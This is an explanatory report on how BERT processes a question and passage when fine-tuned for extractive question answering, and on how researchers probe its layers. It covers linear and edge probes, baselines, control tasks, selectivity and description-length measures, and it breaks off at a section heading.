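# What each layer of BERT encodes when it is fine-tuned for question answering

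## What happens to a question and a passage inside BERT?

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a neural network that converts text into vectors, one for each word or piece of a word. Google researchers released it in October 2018 and reported record results on eleven language tasks (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018, *BERT*). One of these tasks was extractive question answering, in which a system receives a question and a passage and marks the words in the passage that answer the question. BERT computes its vectors in a stack of layers, twelve in the smaller of its two original versions, and each layer produces a new set. To find where the information that identifies the answer appears, along with the grammar and meaning on which it might depend, researchers have trained small classifiers on the vectors from each layer.

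BERT is tiny by 2026 standards, but encoders, the type of network it belongs to, are still widely used because they can process large volumes of text with little compute. *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) lists their main uses as finding documents for a larger model to draw on, filtering training text for such models, and scoring outputs for reinforcement learning. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (Guruprakash and Krithika, 2026) still recommends encoders where the output is "a label, a span, or a retrieval score". When BERT marks an answer in a passage, its output is a span.

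The example used throughout comes from *How Does BERT Answer Questions?* (van Aken, Winter and colleagues, 2019), the main study of BERT's layers after training on question answering. The question is "What is a common punishment in the UK and Ireland?" The passage begins "Currently detention is one of the most common punishments in schools", then lists countries, including the UK and Ireland, and explains what detention involves. The answer is "detention".

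### From words to vectors

BERT first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 entries. Frequent words stay whole, and rarer ones fall into pieces: "flightless" becomes *flight* and *##less*, where the hash signs mark the continuation of a word. The lower-casing version of BERT-base, which van Aken and colleagues used, leaves every word of the example question whole, so that the question comes to eleven tokens:

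*what · is · a · common · punishment · in · the · uk · and · ireland · ?*

Question and passage then go into one sequence, with three special tokens added. A classification token (CLS) opens the sequence, and a separator (SEP) follows the question and again the passage:

CLS *what is a common punishment in the uk and ireland ?* SEP *currently detention is one of the most common* … SEP

Counting from 0, the CLS token has position 0 and the first *detention* has position 14.

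Each token now receives a vector of 768 numbers, the sum of three learned vectors. The token embedding depends only on the vocabulary entry. The segment embedding takes one of two values, A for the question and B for the passage. The position embedding depends on the place in the sequence, and since BERT has learned only 512 of these, 512 tokens is the longest input it can take. After a normalisation step (explained below) the result is the token's starting vector:

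$$h_i^0 = \mathrm{LN}(\mathrm{token}_i + \mathrm{segment}_i + \mathrm{position}_i)$$

The word *detention* occurs three times in the passage. All three copies have the same token embedding and the same segment embedding, so at this stage they differ only in position. Nothing yet connects any of them with the question.

### One encoder block

BERT connects the question and passage in its encoder blocks, whose design comes almost unchanged from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). Every block has the same structure but its own learned weights. Each has a self-attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward step, which transforms each token's vector separately. The formulas below follow one token *i* through block *n*, as in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022), and omit the attention step's constant terms.

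Self-attention runs in parallel in twelve heads. Each head multiplies the incoming vector of every token by three learned matrices, which gives a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, each 64 numbers long. The head then compares the query of token *i* with the keys of all tokens *j* and turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{64})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{64})}, \qquad z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

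The softmax function produces the weights. Dividing the dot products by the square root of 64 keeps them from growing so large that one weight is close to 1 and the rest are close to 0. Attention is then a weighted average of the value vectors. If one head gives the first *detention* a weight of 0.3 on *punishment* in the question, it multiplies the value vector of *punishment* by 0.3 and adds the result to $z_i$, the average it computes for *detention*.

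The block joins the twelve mixtures end to end, multiplies them by a further matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to the vector that came in. The feed-forward step follows. It expands the vector to 3,072 numbers, applies a smooth function called GELU, which lets large positive values through and presses negative ones towards zero, and shrinks the vector back to 768:

$$u_i = \mathrm{LN}\left(h_i^{n-1} + W_O\,[z_i^{(1)}; \ldots; z_i^{(12)}]\right)$$

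$$h_i^{n} = \mathrm{LN}\left(u_i + W_2\,\mathrm{GELU}(W_1 u_i + b_1) + b_2\right)$$

A residual connection adds a step's input to its output, so the step only has to compute a change to the vector. Layer normalisation (LN) subtracts the mean of the vector's 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation and rescales each number with learned factors, which keeps the values in a manageable range from block to block.

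Because the question and passage are in one sequence, *detention* can take up information from *punishment* in the first block, and *punishment* from *detention*. Devlin and colleagues point out that earlier systems often encoded the two texts separately and then matched them, whereas self-attention does both at once. Each token can also draw on tokens to its left and right. The passage names the UK and Ireland only after the first *detention*, so a network in which tokens drew only on those to their left would compute the vector for that *detention* without that part of the sentence. Devlin and colleagues trained such a network for comparison. On the dataset from which the example comes, it reached an F1 score (the overlap in words between predicted and correct answers, out of 100) of 77.8, against 87.9 for a bidirectional network with the same training data. Adding a bidirectional component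 on top of the left-to-right network raised its score to 84.9.

### One vector per token and layer

Each block takes in one vector per token and outputs one vector per token, of the same length and in the same order. A researcher can therefore follow *detention* through the model by looking at position 14, from the starting vector to the output of the twelfth block. These vectors are called hidden states. For one question, an input of 384 tokens, the length that van Aken and colleagues chose for this dataset, produces 13 × 384 × 768 hidden-state values, or about 3.8 million.

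After nine blocks, for example, the hidden state at position 14 has been mixed with information from other positions nine times. It may hold as much about the question as about the word "detention", so it isn't simply a description of that word. Its 768 coordinates also don't keep the same meanings from one layer to the next. Van Aken and colleagues note that the network can transform the whole vector space between layers, so when they plot the tokens, they rely on the distances between tokens within a layer.

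In this report, layer *n* means the output of the *n*-th encoder block, counting from 1, and layer 0 means the input embeddings. BERT-base has 12 layers, hidden states of 768 numbers, and about 110 million parameters. BERT-large has 24 layers, hidden states of 1,024 numbers, and about 340 million parameters. Van Aken and colleagues give the vector size of BERT-base as 512, which is a misprint, since 512 is the maximum number of tokens. Their plots of the "detention" example label the last layer 11, so they count blocks from 0, and their layer 11 is layer 12 here.

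### The span head

On top of the last layer sits the only part that Devlin and colleagues added for question answering, the span head. It consists of a start vector *S* and an end vector *E*, each as long as a hidden state. The dot product of *S* with a token's final hidden state is the token's start score, and the dot product with *E* is its end score. A softmax over the positions turns the start scores into probabilities, and another does the same for the end scores:

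$$P^{\mathrm{start}}_i = \frac{\exp(S \cdot h_i^{12})}{\sum_j \exp(S \cdot h_j^{12})}, \qquad P^{\mathrm{end}}_i = \frac{\exp(E \cdot h_i^{12})}{\sum_j \exp(E \cdot h_j^{12})}$$

The predicted answer is the span from *i* to *j* with the highest sum $S \cdot h_i^{12} + E \cdot h_j^{12}$, provided that *j* does not come before *i*. Here is the calculation for the first five tokens of the passage, with invented scores and as if there were no other tokens:

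| Token | Start score | Start probability | End score | End probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| currently | 1.0 | 0.041 | 3.5 | 0.578 |
| detention | 4.0 | 0.826 | 3.0 | 0.351 |
| is | 0.0 | 0.015 | 0.0 | 0.017 |
| one | 2.0 | 0.112 | 1.0 | 0.047 |
| of | −1.0 | 0.006 | −1.0 | 0.006 |

*Detention* has the highest start score and *currently* has the highest end score, but *currently* comes earlier in the passage, and an answer cannot end before it begins. Among the valid spans, *detention* alone scores highest, with 4.0 + 3.0 = 7.0. *Detention is one* is second with 4.0 + 1.0 = 5.0, and *currently* alone scores 4.5. The head therefore returns "detention". In practice, a length limit, commonly 30 tokens, also rules out longer spans.

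In BERT-base, the two vectors contain 1,536 numbers in total, while the rest of the network has 110 million. The head scores each token separately, with one dot product for the start and one for the end, so it cannot compare *detention* with the question. The blocks below must make any such comparison and, by layer 12, encode the result in the hidden state of *detention* in a form that a single dot product can detect.

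### Pre-training and fine-tuning

BERT's weights come from two rounds of training. In the first, called pre-training, Devlin and colleagues used about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, without any human labels. They chose 15% of the tokens at random and trained the network to predict them from the final hidden states at their positions. They replaced 80% of the chosen tokens with a special mask token and 10% with a random token, and left the remaining 10% unchanged. Because any token might have to be predicted, the network has to keep a usable, context-dependent vector for every one. They also gave the network two stretches of text at a time and trained it to predict, from the hidden state of the CLS token, whether the second had actually followed the first. This round produces pre-trained BERT, which has not yet been trained on any question-answering dataset.

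Fine-tuning starts from these weights, adds the span head, and trains everything together on questions with known answers. If the correct answer runs from position *s* to position *e*, the loss for one question is

$$L = -\log P^{\mathrm{start}}_s - \log P^{\mathrm{end}}_e$$

With the invented numbers, the loss is −log 0.826 − log 0.351 ≈ 0.19 + 1.05 = 1.24. Most of it comes from the end position, where the score of *currently* is too high. The derivative of the loss with respect to each score is the probability minus 1 for the correct token and the probability itself for every other token. A training step therefore raises the end score of *detention* in proportion to 0.649 and lowers that of *currently* in proportion to 0.578, by adjusting both *E* and the weights of all twelve blocks. Devlin and colleagues went through the training questions three times, in batches of 32, which took about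 half an hour on a single Cloud TPU, one of Google's machine-learning processors. BERT-base then scored 88.5 F1 on the development set, and BERT-large scored 90.9.

The loss rewards only correct predictions of the start and end of the answer. It has no term for parts of speech, names, question types or any layer below the last, so any order in the intermediate layers was not put there by design.

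### Four datasets

The example comes from SQuAD 1.1, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, for which crowdworkers wrote questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and highlighted the answers in the text. The dataset contains 107,785 question-answer pairs on 536 articles (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016, *SQuAD*). Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues sorted 192 of the questions by hand and found that only 13.6% required reasoning across several sentences.

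Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) built HotpotQA, a set of about 113,000 question-answer pairs, to require reasoning across more than one Wikipedia document. It labels the supporting facts, which are the sentences a reader needs to answer the question. For SQuAD, van Aken and colleagues count the sentence that contains the answer as the supporting fact.

The bAbI tasks, from *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (2015), are twenty kinds of computer-generated puzzle with a tiny vocabulary and mostly one-word answers. In one of them, a system has to combine "Emily is a wolf" with "Wolves are afraid of cats" to work out what Emily is afraid of. Matching words is not enough to find the answer.

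Natural Questions pairs real Google search queries with whole Wikipedia pages. The answer may be a paragraph, a short span inside it, or missing. *A Pairwise Probe for Understanding BERT Fine-Tuning on Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) reports that the dataset has 307,373 training examples. The dataset was much harder for BERT than SQuAD was. In *A BERT Baseline for the Natural Questions*, Alberti, Lee and Collins (2019) still saw room to improve by 22.5 F1 points on the paragraphs and 23 on the short spans.

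## How is one layer probed, and what does its score measure?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of a token from its hidden state alone. If it succeeds on new text, they take this as evidence that the layer encodes the property. They use a probe because inspecting the 768 numbers at position 14 won't show whether the model represents *detention* as a noun or as the answer. Belinkov's critical review of the method, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), traces it to work from 2015 and 2016 on word vectors and translation networks. The procedure for one property, such as part of speech, is as follows.

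1. Freeze the model, so that none of its weights change from here on. It may be pre-trained BERT or BERT after fine-tuning for question answering.
2. Run labelled text through it and store the hidden state of every token at layer *n*. A common source for parts of speech is the Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences in which annotators marked every word with one of 45 tags. Its training portion has 950,028 words, which makes about 730 million numbers for one layer of BERT-base.
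3. Train a classifier to predict each word's tag from its stored vector.
4. Test the classifier on sentences that played no part in its training.
5. Repeat this with a fresh classifier for every layer from 0 to 12, keeping the data and settings the same, and plot the score against the layer.

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) point out in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* that the encoder is frozen because further training could change its vectors to suit the probing task. The score would then apply to a different model from the one under study. When BERT splits a word into pieces, such as *flight* and *##less*, each piece has its own vector, but the word has only one tag. A common solution is to average the vectors.

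Belinkov stresses that a probe's score depends on the probe and the labelled dataset as well as on the model and its training data. If layer 4 scores 95 in one paper and 93 in another, the difference may therefore be due only to the use of different probes.

### Linear probes and edge probes

A linear probe computes the probability of each label *y* from a hidden state *h* in one step:

$$P(y \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h + b)_y$$

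The matrix *W* has a row of 768 numbers for each label, and *b* has one number for each. A label's score is the dot product of its row with *h*, plus its entry in *b*. With 45 tags, the probe learns 34,605 numbers. The span head works the same way, except that its softmax runs over positions instead of labels. A linear probe on layer 12 is therefore about as powerful as the component that selects BERT's answer.

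A linear probe can add up evidence from different coordinates but cannot make the meaning of one coordinate depend on another. Suppose one coordinate is +1 if the question asks for a person and −1 if it asks for a thing, and another is +1 if the token names a person and −1 if it names a thing. The token fits the question when the two signs agree. A linear score for the four possible cases is $\pm w_1 \pm w_2 + b$. The scores of the two agreeing cases add up to $2b$, and so do those of the two disagreeing cases, so no weights can put both agreeing cases above zero and both disagreeing cases below it. A probe with one hidden layer can separate them. With ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 - x_2)$ equals 2 when the signs agree and 0 when they don't.

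Linear probes are still in wide use, and Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose a reason why they succeed so often. On their account, a hidden state is approximately a sum of products, each of which binds a content, such as *chef*, to a role, such as subject. If $f_i$ and $r_i$ are the vectors for the *i*-th content and its role, then a suitable vector $u_j$ recovers the content in role *j* by multiplication alone:

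$$\sum_i f_i r_i^\top u_j = f_j$$

This is a linear operation, so a linear probe can perform it. Zhang and McCoy built probes directly from such an approximation, and these did about as well as trained probes on several models, including ModernBERT, a newer encoder. But all their English sentences followed one template, with the subject, verb and object in fixed places. The explanation is plausible for such sentences, but it hasn't been tested on a question with a long passage.

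Many properties belong to a phrase or to a pair of phrases, and for these Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, designed edge probing. The probe receives the hidden states of one or two marked spans and has to label the span, or the relation between the two. In "detention is one of the most common punishments", the spans *detention* and *one* would have the label "nominal subject", because *detention* is the subject of a clause whose grammatical head is *one*. The probe first projects every hidden state in a span down to 256 numbers, with separate weights for the first and second span (*k* = 1 or 2):

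$$e_i^{(k)} = A^{(k)} h_i^n + b^{(k)}$$

It then pools each span into one vector. A learned vector $w^{(k)}$ gives every token in the span a score, a softmax over the span turns the scores into weights, and the result is the weighted sum:

$$a_i^{(k)} = \mathrm{softmax}_i\left(w^{(k)} \cdot e_i^{(k)}\right), \qquad r^{(k)} = \sum_{i \in \mathrm{span}\,k} a_i^{(k)} e_i^{(k)}$$

Finally, it joins the two span vectors end to end and passes them through a two-layer network (MLP, for multi-layer perceptron). A sigmoid function σ converts the score of each label into a probability:

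$$P(\mathrm{label}\ \ell) = \sigma\left(W\,\mathrm{MLP}([r^{(1)}; r^{(2)}]) + b\right)_\ell$$

With the sigmoid, each label is a separate yes-or-no decision, so one pair of spans can have several labels. Tenney and colleagues fed the probe a weighted mix of BERT's layers, but the probe works equally well on a single layer.

An edge probe can label spans of any length and the relations between them, and its hidden layers can combine coordinates as the person-or-thing example requires. A linear probe on one token can do neither, and it can extract hardly anything that an edge probe cannot, since the edge probe's 256 dimensions leave ample room for a few dozen labels. But a linear probe's success is more informative, because it shows that the property lies along fixed directions in the layer, where another linear reader, such as the span head, could also pick it up. When an edge probe succeeds,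 its own hidden layers may have computed part of the property.

Both kinds have access only to the tokens they receive. If an edge probe correctly labels *detention* as the subject, any information it used about the rest of the sentence must have come from the hidden states of *detention* and *one*. The researcher supplies the spans, so Tenney and colleagues warn against comparing the probe's scores with those of systems that must find the spans as well as label them.

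### F1 and three baselines

Edge-probing results usually come as F1 scores. For a given label, let TP be the number of spans to which the probe correctly assigns it, FP the number to which it assigns the label wrongly, and FN the number of spans with that label that it misses. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

The F1 score for a SQuAD answer comes from the same formula, applied to the words of the predicted and correct answers. For a task with several labels, micro F1 adds up the counts over all labels and applies the formula once, while macro F1 applies it to each label separately and averages the results.

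Macro and micro F1 can differ widely when some labels are rare. For example, a probe might label 100 names as places when 90 are places and 10 are organisations. For "place", TP is 90, FP is 10 and FN is 0, so F1 is 0.95. For "organisation", TP is 0, so F1 is 0. Macro F1 is the average of the two, 0.47. Micro F1 pools the counts (TP 90, FP 10, FN 10) and comes to 0.90. Tenney and colleagues report micro F1, in which frequent labels dominate, so a probe may score well and still fail on every rare label.

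The probe in the example is a majority-class baseline. It always predicts the most frequent label, so its score shows how well a probe can do using label frequencies alone. That score depends on the task. Tenney and colleagues tested BERT-base on ambiguous pronouns, using a dataset with equal numbers of true and false pronoun-noun pairs, and their probe scored 54.9. That would be a solid result on a task with twenty equally frequent labels, but random guessing scores about 50 on this one.

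A probe can usually predict a word's part of speech from the word alone. Tenney, Das and Pavlick found that a probe on BERT's layer 0, which has no information about neighbouring words, tagged 89% of words correctly. A probe on the word embeddings is therefore a second necessary baseline, because only a later layer's improvement over it can come from context. In the experiments of Tenney and colleagues, BERT-base improved on this baseline by 8 points for part of speech (from 88.4 to 96.7) and by almost 25 points for the relation between two nouns (from 57.4 to 82.0).

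Even this gain need not come from training. An encoder with random weights still mixes each token's vector with those of its neighbours, and a probe can learn to exploit the mixture. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured the effect on ELMo, a language model from 2018 that computes context-dependent word vectors with two recurrent layers on top of its word embeddings. They kept the trained embeddings and replaced all the weights above them with random matrices. The accuracies of an edge probe, in per cent, were as follows:

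| Task | Word embeddings | First layer, random weights | First layer, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3 | 95.7 | 97.8 |
| Type of phrase | 75.9 | 77.6 | 86.4 |
| Grammatical relation | 80.9 | 90.3 | 94.0 |
| Type of name | 92.3 | 93.5 | 95.0 |
| Semantic role | 81.1 | 84.4 | 91.9 |
| Same referent | 89.9 | 90.7 | 92.9 |
| Relation between nouns | 55.8 | 69.1 | 75.2 |

In part-of-speech tagging, a layer with random weights already achieves 4.4 of the 6.5 points that the trained layer gains over the embeddings, but in identifying phrase types it achieves only 1.7 of 10.5. Without this baseline, a researcher would credit training with a gain in part-of-speech tagging that comes mostly from the architecture. Belinkov also recommends comparing the probe with human performance or a system built for the task, to show how much higher its score could be.

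### Control tasks

These baselines don't show how much a probe has memorised from its training data. The test sentences are new, but most of their words also appear in the training data. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that can recognise *walk* from its hidden state and remember that it was a verb in training. To measure this ability, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) gave its probes a second task that they could solve only by memorising.

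They assigned every word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn with the frequencies that the 45 tags have in real text, and then relabelled the whole corpus accordingly. *Detention* might become an adverb and *punishment* a preposition, and all three occurrences of *detention* in the example passage would then be adverbs. Nothing about English predicts these labels, so a probe has to recognise each word and recall its tag. On words that never occurred in the training data it can only guess. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

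$$\mathrm{selectivity} = \mathrm{accuracy}_{\mathrm{linguistic}} - \mathrm{accuracy}_{\mathrm{control}}$$

Hewitt and Liang ran their experiments on ELMo. On its first layer they found:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
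| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The four probes have almost the same accuracy on real tags. On random tags, the probe with 1,000 hidden units still gets 92.8% right, so its 97.3% on real tags may come largely from memorization. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units lowers accuracy on real tags by a tenth of a point and more than triples selectivity. Dropout, the usual protection against overfitting, which switches off random units during training, lowered the 1,000-unit probe's selectivity from 4.5 to 4.1.

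The results are less clear for a harder task, in which the probe has to find each word's grammatical parent. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word to attach to itself, the first word or the last word of the sentence, and kept that assignment for every occurrence of the word. A bilinear probe, which scores a pair of hidden states by multiplying both with one matrix, reached 89.0% on the real task and a selectivity of 6.6. A probe with one hidden layer reached 92.3% but did even better on the control task, for a selectivity of −0.7. After tuning, the probes with hidden layers were still less selective than the bilinear one, though the best of them was still more accurate. Hewitt and Liang conclude that a bilinear function cannot extract some information about sentence structure, and they accept a less selective probe in such cases.

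Selectivity can also change the ranking of layers. A linear probe predicts parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity is higher in the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify in the first layer because it is closer to the embeddings, so the probe can rely more on memorisation there. A probe on an untrained encoder reached 96.3%, almost matching the second layer, but its selectivity was only 20.6. A half-point difference in accuracy between neighbouring layers is therefore weak evidence about where a property is encoded.

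Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that memory is part of knowing a language, since nobody can deduce from rules what *dog* means, and that a measure that penalises memory favours bad learners. They also note that a look-up table solves the control task as well as anything can. Both points are correct, but they matter less when comparing layers. The probe itself stores any memorised list of words and tags, so a layer that only lets the probe recognise the word contributes no more than layer 0 would.

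Another objection is that selectivity assumes only the probe can solve a random control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaces the classifier with a prompt to the language model itself. This method scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. If the model helps solve the control task, selectivity no longer measures the probe alone.

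A more practical difficulty for question answering is that control tasks suit properties of words, and Belinkov notes that it's unclear how to extend them to whole sentences. Whether a sentence is a supporting fact depends on the question, and few sentences occur twice, so there is no vocabulary of sentences to label at random. Researchers now adapt the idea to whatever a probe might exploit. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether a hidden state taken from a model's written-out reasoning will produce the right answer when transplanted. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the true labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers under study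 beat the shuffled-label control. A probe for supporting facts would need the same check if those sentences tend to appear early in the passage.

The original formula for selectivity remains standard, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents it. A control task rules out only the shortcut it was designed to test for, and there may be others, so the review goes too far in taking high selectivity to mean that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property.

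### Counting bits instead of errors

Voita and Titov keep the probe but score it by description length. In their setup, a sender has the hidden states and their labels, a receiver has only the hidden states, and the sender must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that gives the correct label probability *p*, sending that label takes −log₂ *p* bits, which is 0 bits at *p* = 1, 1 bit at *p* = 0.5, and 2 bits at *p* = 0.25. A better probe therefore shortens the message, but the receiver needs the probe too, so description length counts the bits for both the labels and the probe.

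In the online version of the code, sender and receiver train the same probe on the labels already sent. The sender transmits a first block of $t_1$ labels without any probe, at log₂ *K* bits each for *K* possible labels. Both sides train a probe on that block, use it to encode the next block, train again on everything sent so far, and continue until the last of the *S* blocks:

$$L^{\mathrm{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

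Here $\theta_i$ stands for the probe's weights after training on the first $t_i$ labels. A small invented example has 80 tokens with four possible labels, in blocks that end at 10, 20, 40 and 80. In layer A, the pattern is easy to learn, and in layer B it takes more examples:

| Labels sent | Training labels | Layer A, bits per label | Layer A, total | Layer B, bits per label | Layer B, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
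| 1–10 | 0 | 2 | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| 11–20 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| 21–40 | 20 | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 20 |
| 41–80 | 40 | 0.25 | 10 | 0.25 | 10 |
| All | | | 50 | | 70 |

By the last block, both probes give the correct label a probability of about 0.84, so testing them at that point would not show a difference between the layers. The description length is 50 bits for layer A and 70 bits for layer B, compared with 160 bits without a probe. Layer B needs 20 more bits than layer A because its probe learns the pattern more slowly.

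Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers. On ELMo's word embeddings, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%), which would make no sense if accuracy measured what the embeddings encode. The description length was 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of the ten probe settings they tried on this layer, but description length was always shorter for the real ones. They also used a version of the code that transmits the probe's weights explicitly and removes unneeded units. It kept between 33 and 75 of the 1,000 units in each hidden layer for the real tags, and between 137 and 481 for the random ones.

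In their comparison of random seeds, which set a probe's starting weights, changing the seed changed which ELMo layer scored higher. With one seed, the probe scored 97.48% on the first layer and 97.31% on the second. With another, it scored 97.38% and 97.48%. The layers' description lengths differed clearly, at 96 kilobits for the first and 115 for the second.

Selectivity gives the opposite ranking because the two measures treat word recognition differently. If a layer makes a word easy to recognise, and the word suggests its tag, the message becomes shorter. Selectivity subtracts much of this advantage. Both measures are valid, so a paper that names the "best" layer for a property has to state which one it uses.

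### Can a layer know more than the sentence?

Pimentel and colleagues attack the enterprise at a deeper level. If probing is meant to find out how much information a representation *R* contains about a label *T*, they argue, then the natural quantity is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing *R* reduces uncertainty about *T*:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

*H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the label without *R*, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is what remains with it. Nobody can compute the second term directly, but a probe gives a bound. Its average cost in bits per label, $H_q(T \mid R)$, is never smaller than *H*(*T* | *R*), so

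$$I(T;R) \geq H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

A better probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, there is no reason to prefer simple probes, and it is a false contrast to ask whether the layer encodes the property or the probe has learned the task.

The next step concerns the layers themselves. BERT computes its hidden states from the sentence *S* and nothing else. According to a theorem called the data-processing inequality, no computation on *S* can add information about *T*. A layer can therefore hold at most as much information about parts of speech, or about the answer, as the question and passage do. Pimentel and colleagues go further and assume that no two tokens in any contexts ever receive exactly the same vector. Since there are only countably many sentences and the space of real vectors is uncountable, they call the assumption mild, though they set aside the limited precision of numbers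 in a computer. Under it, one could in principle reconstruct the sentence from its vectors, so nothing has been lost either:

$$I(T;S) = I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S))$$

The argument holds for any layer whose vectors meet the assumption. All such layers contain the same information about every property, so none of them encodes more about part of speech than the others.

However, a probe usually takes a single token's vector as input. At layer 0, the vector of *detention* contains only the word, its segment and its position, so the first block can add information from elsewhere in the sequence. But the same assumption implies that a single vector already identifies the whole input once attention has mixed the tokens, so added information cannot explain why a probe's score keeps rising from layer 3 to layer 6.

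The ease of extraction does rise. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this interpretation, and their own experiments point to it. They trained strong probes on a multilingual BERT in eleven languages and compared them with probes on fastText, a set of fixed word vectors. For part of speech, BERT led in only five languages, by less than 9% of the total uncertainty, and trailed by 4.2% in Turkish. In theory it can't trail, because BERT's vectors identify the word and so contain everything that fastText offers, but the probes couldn't extract it all from a finite training set. For grammatical relations, BERT led in every language, by at most about 12%, in English, where it reduced the remaining uncertainty from 1.00 to 0.45 bits.

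Pimentel and colleagues knew of no rigorous definition of ease, with one possible exception: the theory of usable information, or V-information, that Xu and colleagues published in 2020. It replaces the ideal reader with a limited family of readers 𝒱, such as all linear probes, and measures how much the best member of that family gains from *R*:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R), \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R) = \min_{q \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 q(T \mid R)\right]$$

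$H_{\mathcal{V}}(T)$ is the average log loss of the best reader in 𝒱 when that reader ignores *R*. If 𝒱 contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. For a limited family, computation can increase usable information, as the person-or-thing example shows. If the four cases are equally frequent, whether the token fits the question has an entropy of 1 bit. The two coordinates determine the answer completely, so mutual information is also 1 bit. The best linear reader can only give each outcome a probability of 0.5, so usable information for a linear reader is 0. If the feed-forward step of the next block computes whether the signs agree and writes the result into a separate coordinate, usable information for a linear reader rises to 1 bit, while mutual information remains 1 bit.

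The reply is consistent with the theorem. Linear-probe scores across BERT's layers show where a property is in a form that a linear layer can use. This is worth measuring because the span head is itself linear and needs the answer in that form at layer 12. The case for linear probes is weaker in the middle of the network, because the remaining encoder blocks can perform nonlinear operations and may well use information that a linear probe misses.

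Pimentel and colleagues also proposed a replacement for control tasks. They apply a function *c* that removes everything from the hidden state except the word's identity, and measure the gain, $I(T;R) - I(T;c(R))$. According to Belinkov, later work showed that this criterion and selectivity are almost equivalent, in theory and in experiments. Researchers now describe probes more carefully because of the dispute, but they use much the same controls.

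### What a low score means

A probe may score low on a property that the network does represent, because the probe cannot read the form it takes. Belinkov documents that several early probing studies took low accuracy as a sign that the property was absent, which the uniqueness argument already makes doubtful. On the same ELMo vectors, a bilinear probe found the grammatical parent of 89.0% of words and a probe with two hidden layers found 93.9%. The bilinear probe's lower score was partly due to the probe itself. However, the selectivity of the probe with hidden layers was only 1.9, so some of the difference may come from what that probe learned in training rather than from information in the vectors.

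A probe may also score low because it had too little training data or because the information is somewhere else. Tenney, Das and Pavlick point out that evidence about one span may be spread over several layers, so a classifier on a single layer would miss part of it. The information may also be in other tokens. If a layer marked the end of the answer only on the word after it, a probe that reads the answer's own tokens would miss it. A low score therefore shows only that this kind of probe, with this amount of data, could not predict the property from these vectors. Even when the score is high, the model may never use the information the probe extracts.

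The way researchers obtain the vectors can shift a layer profile. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, probed every layer of ten models, including BERT-large, for 58 properties of words, such as how concrete a word is or how early people learn it. Most of these properties are ratings or reaction times, so the probe is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, and the score is *R*², the share of the variation between words that the probe predicts. For each property and layer, they divided 4,000 words into five parts and tested the probe on each part in turn after training it on the other four. They split the training words again to choose the penalty. Repeating the procedure ten times gave 50 estimates for each property and layer.

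All the probes were run on words in isolation, on words in a fixed question ("What is the meaning of the word …?") and on the average of each word's vectors in 50 natural sentences. Scores for isolated words peaked more sharply and in later layers. With context, scores varied less across layers, and large parts of the network stayed at 80 to 90% of the best score, so the "best" layer was only slightly better than many others.

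Tikhomirova and Wulff also report selectivity, which they calculate as *R*² on the true values minus *R*² on shuffled ones. Unlike with the original measure, remembering a word's value doesn't help on the test words, because each word occurs only once in their data. *R*² on shuffled values was therefore always negative, between −0.58 and −0.01, so subtracting it raises the score, especially where the regression overfits most. In the five encoders, the best layer was in the last fifth of the layers in about 30% of cases according to plain *R*², but in only about 7% according to selectivity.

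## In which layers can grammar and meaning be read before fine-tuning?

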